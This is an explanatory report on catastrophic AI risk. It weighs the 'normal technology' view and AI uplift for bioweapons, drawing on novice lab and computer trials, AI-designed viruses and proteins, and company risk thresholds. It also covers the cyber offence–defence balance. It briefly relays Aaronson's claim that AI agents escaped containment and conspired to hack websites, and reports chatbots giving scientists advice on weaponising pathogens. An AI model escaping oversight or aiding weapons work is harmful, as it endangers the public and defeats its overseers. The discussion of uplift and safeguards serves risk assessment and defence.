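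For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. But this work requires many agencies to cooperate for years, and they admit that the American federal government is bad at that. Their case for wanting resilience is stronger than their case for expecting it in time, so some restrictions might be useful to allow more time for building it. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start, but think that trying to keep capabilities from spreading would gain a few months at most.

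### Wide access as a safeguard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to strengthen defences but doesn't rely on AI being adopted slowly. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defending easier than attacking. His examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He prefers defences that don't depend on trusting a central authority, because he fears that a single company or government in charge of AI could become tyrannical.

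Buterin takes the danger from superintelligence more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This would need central coordination, so even he doesn't think wide access is enough in every case.

The general case for open-weight models is similar. If the best models are public, a hospital can run one on its own computers, independent researchers can study its faults without the developer's permission, and no executive can cut off everyone else's access. Narayanan and Kapoor add that open release increases competition and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Forethought concedes that equal access would make a coup harder, which also supports this case.

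Equal access to AI may still help attackers more than defenders, because only defenders have to get their measures through the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A model might help design a treatment quickly, but Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10–15 years. Slow adoption could therefore make AI more dangerous for a time, because it would delay vaccines and repairs more than attacks.

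Open release also conflicts with some of their other advice. They want governments to promote it cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, and they admit that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But a government that changed course could restrict only models that had not yet been published.

### Risks of unknown size

AI Impacts notes that the vulnerable-world argument, like other arguments for catastrophe, is open to the objection that it describes an effect without giving its size. It adds that many technologies speed up progress in other fields, and that AI isn't clearly worse than the rest.

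Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and the 2% reflected what astronomers hadn't yet measured. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because research may show that it depends on false assumptions about how people build and use AI.

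They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of one. An insurer, by contrast, can count past car crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press for hardly asking where such claims came from, because it assumed that the people who build AI know best.

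These are good reasons not to treat any one figure as a measurement. Even Righetti's researched estimate for bioterrorism had a very wide range. But this uncertainty doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't attached probabilities to their own forecasts, and their claim that change will be slow also needs a timescale, since a delay of 20 years would give societies far more time to prepare than a delay of two. The asteroid example also supports taking speculative risks seriously, because astronomers had to keep observing the asteroid to learn whether it was dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should pay for that kind of research on AI.

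### How the predictions stood in late 2026

Their predictions about the economy have mostly held. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when Thompson wrote in May 2026, American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. In July, Narayanan added that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable, although AI had nearly matched them almost a decade earlier.

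He thinks poor reliability explains much of this. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose a lot, but their reliability improved by only 5–10 percentage points. A system that is 70% accurate might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a business could use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at every task, which would make it nearly useless for automation.

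Unreliability does more to keep AI from treating a hospital's patients than to keep it from attacking the hospital's computers. An agent that could break into only one computer system in ten would be too unreliable for most jobs, but if it tried 50 systems, and each attempt was independent, it would have a 99.5% chance of getting into at least one. A ruler who wanted machines to run a country would need them to be much more reliable, so unreliability limits domination more than destruction.

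Software is a harder case. Narayanan divides a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product they can answer for. He says AI speeds up only the writing, perhaps a third of the work. If so, a programmer could finish only 1.5 times as much even if AI wrote the code instantly. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Either AI has also sped up much of the other two thirds, or the amount of code is a poor measure of the work done. METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress gives the second explanation some support.

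Mathematics fits this view less well. In July, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere near the great moments of human creativity, when somebody finds a surprising connection between fields. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As late as October, Tao didn't expect a proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

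The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and mathematicians are still trying to understand it. It may contain a new connection of the kind Tao described, in which case Narayanan underestimated AI's creativity. Otherwise, AI can solve some of the hardest problems without that creativity. Tao later said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the work, which suggests the second possibility. Either way, a lack of humanlike creativity now looks like a weaker limit on what AI can do.

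Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI is best at work a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published ten days before the Riemann announcement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. They also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. The distinction is reasonable but not wholly reassuring, because some dangerous work is also easy to check. For example, running a program designed to break into a computer shows whether it works.

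The advances in mathematics also reached other people without a slow period of adoption. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that OpenAI released more than 350 findings across many fields, and that Tao fears young mathematicians may lose years of work. A company could run its own model and publish the results without universities changing how they worked. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply when a result has to pass through other organisations before it has an effect.

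One result fits their belief that technical leads are short. On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. This question is related to the P versus NP problem. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. But both are leading companies, and their proofs don't show that anyone else could have done the same.

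In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for security flaws tended to favour defenders, but by May 2026 they thought AI might upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also wrote in their 2025 guide that keeping AI under control didn't seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthrough. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disagrees and considers technical progress on alignment urgent. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many other computer scientists once said the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. He writes that all this has now happened, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new threshold.

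### What would count as evidence against them

Aaronson's complaint applies only partly to Narayanan and Kapoor. They said in September 2025, before these advances, that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more confident in it. They expected capabilities to rise and claimed only that the effects would follow slowly. Their position is therefore consistent, but no laboratory achievement can refute its central claim. Evidence against it would have to come mostly from how people use AI.

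Rapid adoption in consequential work would be such evidence. In 2025 they said they had seen no examples, even where regulation was absent, and called the rate of adoption a key measure to watch. They also predicted that AI would not clearly outdo trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A large and lasting lead over the best forecasters would refute the forecasting prediction, but matching them would not. The Reddit experiment that Davidson described doesn't test the persuasion prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds in an online argument.

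Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to watch for capability thresholds. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks, such as publishing an iPhone app, to provide early warning of abilities that might soon be widespread. They have said that reaching such thresholds would put their claims about human and institutional barriers under much more pressure.

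The most important test of their view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to it and that outside obstacles would limit its effects, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong "wholesale", because their claims depend so much on one another.

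They have begun to test this themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes giving AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the two papers rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using the models. When other AI systems reviewed the work and found faults, the agents mostly added caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as their own reputation for doubting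 explosive progress, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

How much a failure like this matters depends on the share of research that AI can't yet do. If AI made half of the work 100 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would go about twice as fast. If it did the same for 99% of the work, research would go about 50 times as fast. Removing the last few obstacles would therefore speed up research far more than removing the first ones, so AI's effect on the pace of research could stay modest for years and then grow very quickly.

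## Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

Starting an epidemic takes a long chain of steps, and the case for fearing small groups depends on how much AI helps with the steps that require skill. Researchers can test part of this safely by giving some people AI and others only the internet, setting everyone the same questions or harmless laboratory work, and comparing the results. In the main recent study of computer-based tasks, people with AI did much better than those without it. In the largest trial of laboratory work, the two groups did about equally well, but that trial used models from mid-2025.

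### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such advice into working experiments (METR, 2026). The non-profit Active Site ran a trial to find out, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

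Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff taught participants safety and told them what each task should achieve, but not how to do it. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

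Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Active Site had expected far more people to finish. It planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while outside experts and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

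Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in his study of bioterrorism risk that AI would let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work. At the top of the trial's range, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a rise of about 10 percentage points. So the trial doesn't support his assumption, but it doesn't rule it out either.

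There were weaker signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

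After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the range includes no effect. The estimate suggests a modest benefit and makes a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely for novices using those models.

A real attacker's task would be harder than the participants' in some ways and easier in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't make participants join the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker wouldn't have these advantages. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, whereas participants couldn't send emails or post questions on forums.

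### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, because better models would fix bad advice but might do little to make up for a lack of manual skill.

Hong and colleagues found some support for each. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, though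 one would expect them to do better if the models had been supplying the missing skill.

But the models also made mistakes unrelated to anyone's manual skill. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A virologist might have noticed the errors, but a novice would usually have spent days in the lab on an experiment that could not work.

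Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and did the analysis with researchers at RAND. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the task of joining DNA. The first step of that task, choosing the right pieces from a list, needs no manual skill.

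The success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original analysis implied. That analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants as choosing correctly, of whom 12 made the right product. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. Nobody can tell whether the people who used the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway.

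If better models had led all 60 people who ordered materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been more careful in the lab. The number who finished all three core tasks would not have doubled either. Only four of the 12 who joined the DNA correctly also completed the other two, and producing the virus was the one task in which slightly fewer people reached the halfway milestone with AI than without it.

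Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and are much better at handling badly worded questions, which novices often ask. This is the best evidence that repeating the trial with current models might produce a different result, though it concerns the quality of the advice, not what anyone managed to do with it.

### Better results at a computer

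Early studies found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes two. In one, OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them students and half biologists with doctorates, on questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, compared with the internet alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other, RAND had teams plan imaginary attacks with and without AI, and judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

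Later models did far better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy switched between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Each of them worked either with AI or with only the internet, usually on a single long task.

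AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer. The improvement is large by either measure, although novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about working out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31% for experts. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. These comparisons somewhat favor the novices, because the experts had only 15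 to 30 minutes for each question.

Participants showed no benefit from AI on one task, a long problem in virus design. Those with AI scored 53.4%, while those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they think this meant participants had to read the right source but not find it. If so, much of AI's usual advantage comes from finding the right information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

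That advantage still matters. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting an organised answer to a question and searching for the pieces, probably without success. In these studies, the comparison group had a search engine and still did much worse, which counts against the early sceptics' argument that chatbots only repeated what a search engine could find.

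Both Zhang and colleagues and Active Site used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. The kind of work is a more likely reason. On the computer tasks, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, and novices who deferred to the AI tended to do better. In the laboratory, novices who deferred to the AI sometimes used the wrong piece of DNA.

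Other tests show that scores depend heavily on the form of the question. *LABBench2* (2026) made a popular set of biology tasks more realistic, for example by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice, and accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. By contrast, leading models already match or beat human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on practical jobs that combine biology and software.

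The Virology Capabilities Test is also becoming less informative. The newest models that Hindustan Times lists score within a few points of each other, between 55% and 61%, which is well over twice the expert average. o3 had already outscored nearly all the experts when it gave Active Site's novices little help, so an even higher score is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a newer model.

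### How long it takes to learn the rest

"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also work with SecureBio, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate these times in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026).

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring tiny volumes and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
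| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that people who rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard treat all of these as a single obstacle. Thousands of teenagers and amateurs learn the skills in the upper rows every year. The kind of judgement in the last row is rare, but they don't think every dangerous project needs it.

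These estimates are the opinions of experienced scientists rather than measurements, and the Active Site trial only partly matches them. More than half of the people with no AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the trial's designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet so few participants could measure liquids accurately at the start that Active Site relaxed the requirement on the second day, and about 19 in 20 failed to complete the core tasks. The trial totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. By the estimates in the table, that is enough time to learn the manual techniques and perhaps to learn to follow a procedure, but not much else. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show that participants would also have failed after six months of practice.

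In an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers asked ten employees who had never done laboratory biology to make a common bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The people with AI seemed to do a little better, though the AI's wrong answers also slowed them down. Ten people are far too few to tell a real effect from luck.

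AI may be able to replace some of the judgement in the lower rows, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, which the Virology Capabilities Test measures, but not yet all of it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), an August test of how well models understand and change laboratory procedures, found them fairly good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse at sensing which approach an expert would think best.

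Machines could also take over some of the manual work. In a demonstration for *ABC-Bench*, a small OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot that moves liquids between containers, and the robot used them to join pieces of DNA. This is a routine procedure, and the robot was already set up in a working laboratory. Growing cells and noticing when they look unhealthy would be harder to automate. Still, most of Active Site's novices failed at tasks like joining DNA, and the robot did this without anyone needing the manual skill.

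### What trained biologists gain

Someone with a doctorate in biology already knows most of what is in the table. AI could help them sooner than it helps a novice, because an expert knows what to ask and notices wrong answers. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither increase was statistically significant.

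AI companies' own tests since then have found larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus when they had Claude Opus 4.5 as when they had only the internet. In a similar trial in 2026, plans made with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for plans made with an older model. None of the plans was judged fully workable. These trials tested written plans, and there doesn't seem to be any public trial of trained biologists using AI in the lab.

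Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the tests the company ran before releasing them in September. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios using a version with most of its safeguards removed, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The specialists judged most of the scenarios feasible, but had guided the model towards them.

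In another exercise, Anthropic paired each of five PhD biologists with someone skilled at using AI, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

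This suggests that AI can help a good scientist work in an unfamiliar branch of biology. It is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because there were only five teams and none worked without AI. The specialists also noticed that parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had missed. Elsewhere in the tests, the model gave figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or turned out to be guesses, and it kept returning to the same design. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes.

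Anthropic uses such results to judge whether each model has reached either of two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

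The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed that line, and describes its approach as conservative. Other companies took similar precautions. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach its "high-risk" level for biology, and was adding tests and safeguards in advance. This caution makes sense, because a company that waited for proof might release a dangerous model in the meantime. But it also means that a high-risk classification doesn't show that a novice has succeeded at anything.

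The companies have become less sure that their models fall short of CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, the model before 5.1, did fall short, but called this decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. Anthropic has since released a newer pair of models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version keeps strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for the less restricted one.

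The importance of AI's help to experts depends on who is likely to attack. Suppose that AI doubles an expert's chance of success from 20% to 40%, and triples a novice's from 1% to 3%. Each attempt by an expert then carries 20 percentage points of extra risk, compared with two for a novice, so novices would have to make ten times as many attempts to add as much danger. They may well do so, since there are so many more of them, and Righetti's figures tend to support this if AI ever makes a large share of science graduates capable of building a biological weapon. Until then, the people to worry about most may be those with some training who lack one particular skill, and hardly any trials have included them.

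In April 2026, several scientists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that the models had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays Stanford microbiologist David Relman's account that one chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Relman's experience is evidence that a model can offer an expert something new, but it doesn't show that anyone else could have recognised which parts were right or carried them out.

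### Viruses and proteins that AI designs

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge, but specialised design tools could produce organisms that have never existed, which would matter more for CB-2 than for CB-1. Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used one such tool to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria but not people. The tool, Evo, is a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. In September 2025 the group reported that it had tested about 300 of the designs in the laboratory and that 16 had produced working viruses.

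Hie's aim was medical, since bacteriophages can kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. But the result showed that AI can write the whole genome of a working virus, whereas earlier tools had designed single proteins. According to SFist, Hie says the same tools can be used for harm.

This is still far from designing a new human disease. The genomes were tiny, at around 5,000 letters, and closely based on a virus that biologists have studied for decades. About 95% of the designs failed, so the group had to test hundreds of them, which is easy in a dish of bacteria. Testing a human virus that way would mean infecting people. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Montague's argument that a new agent would need a large programme of real-world testing therefore still holds here, even if a computer designs the agent.

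Design tools used to require considerable expertise to operate, because each program accepted only certain inputs and scientists had to combine several. General models are beginning to remove that difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6 models design new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. A researcher can describe in plain language where a protein should attach and roughly what shape it should have. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets, though specialised models helped supply the sequences and pick the candidates.

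A protein that sticks to its target is much simpler than a virus that spreads, and most uses of such proteins are medical. AI changes who can design them. The Active Site trial provides little evidence on this question, because its participants were copying a known virus.

### The trial that would settle more of it

Simply repeating the Active Site trial with late-2026 models would be useful, but it would have the same statistical weakness. By a standard calculation, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than four times as many people as Active Site recruited, and each participant would need months of laboratory time.

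Trials that recruited people with some training would need fewer participants to get a clear answer. If 30% of biology graduates could finish the work with the internet alone, and AI doubled that to 60%, about 45 people in each group would be enough. Researchers could use even fewer experts by giving each one two equally hard tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing each person's two results. A good trial would include complete novices, recent biology graduates and experienced researchers, since the dispute is largely about which of them AI helps.

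It should also last longer, perhaps three to six months, which is the time Righetti estimates most would-be attackers would need to succeed within. Participants would then have time to set up the laboratory and join all the stages together, again with a harmless virus. They should have trained themselves properly to use AI, rather than for just four hours, and have access to AI agents and any equipment that a member of the public could hire.

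If graduates with the best current models still finished no more often than those with only the internet, it would be hard to keep claiming that AI will soon let small groups cause epidemics. A large effect would be alarming, but it wouldn't translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

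Such a trial would take most of a year to run and publish, and by then the models it tested would be out of date. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, but in November 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues were already describing mistakes that newer models had stopped making. Their method offers a partial remedy. Researchers can keep the questions that novices asked in the lab, ask each new model the same questions before its release, and have experts check the answers. This would show within days whether the advice had improved, and a company could then decide whether it had improved enough to justify another trial with people.

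## Do defenders keep up with attackers?

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, so a more capable attacker won't necessarily be more successful. The result depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. In software, both sides now use AI heavily, and 2026 produced a good deal of evidence about which side gains. There is much less evidence in biology, where defences work differently.

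Some people doubt that new technology shifts the balance between attack and defense much. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues this partly from a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that such deaths don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945. It is more informative to look at one kind of attack at a time and, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends, to ask which way AI shifts the balance rather than who is ahead.

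### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that growing effort on both sides of a conflict favours attackers at first and defenders later. One of their cases is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share *f* of them. The attacker finds 100·*f* flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − *f* of those, which leaves 100·*f*·(1 − *f*) that only the attacker knows about.

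| Share each side finds | Found by the attacker | Also found by the defender | Known only to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 9 |

Better search tools help attackers until both sides are finding half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. When each side finds only a tenth of the flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is useful. By the time each finds nine tenths, the defender already knows most of what the attacker has found.

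Attackers and defenders may not be equally good at finding flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds them independently. If attackers found 90% and defenders found 50%, attackers would know of about 45 flaws that defenders had missed. If defenders found 90% and attackers found 50%, that number would fall to about five. This difference is the case for giving defenders the best tools first.

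Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border has much less than half the value of a complete one, because the attacker can go round it. In their general model, defence eventually wins if it can stop an attack at any point it fully covers and can cover every point, though it can sometimes win without meeting these conditions. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, about two out of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and about 20 out of 100 get past 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could solve this by firing ever more interceptors, because the interceptors would start to get in each other's way.

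The model of software flaws treats the attackers' and defenders' searches as independent, but if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would favour defenders. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, whereas programmers and AI systems write new code all the time. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that AI assistants now produce throwaway applications whose flaws never appear in any public register. Defenders reach the safe end of the table only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

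### What slow patching changes

In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, somebody has to confirm the flaw and write a patch, and then every user has to install it. If users install patches in time for only a share *p* of the flaws that the defender finds, the attacker can use 100·*f*·(1 − *p*·*f*) of the flaws he has found.

| Share of known flaws patched in time | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
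|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 31 | 29 |
| Half | 10 | 38 | 50 |

If users patch half or fewer of the known flaws in time, the number an attacker can exploit never falls as both sides search more thoroughly. Every improvement in search tools then helps attackers.

Patches can also reveal flaws to attackers, who can study a published patch instead of searching for the flaw themselves. In the table's middle case, where each side finds half the flaws and users patch half of the known ones in time, studying patches would raise the number of flaws attackers can use from 38 to 50. Most real attacks use flaws that defenders know about. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) reports that the security firm Flashpoint found that more than 80% of the flaws attackers had exploited over four years already had a patch or a workaround.

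### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

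Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. The project was an attempt to raise defenders' share of discovered flaws before attackers could raise theirs. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

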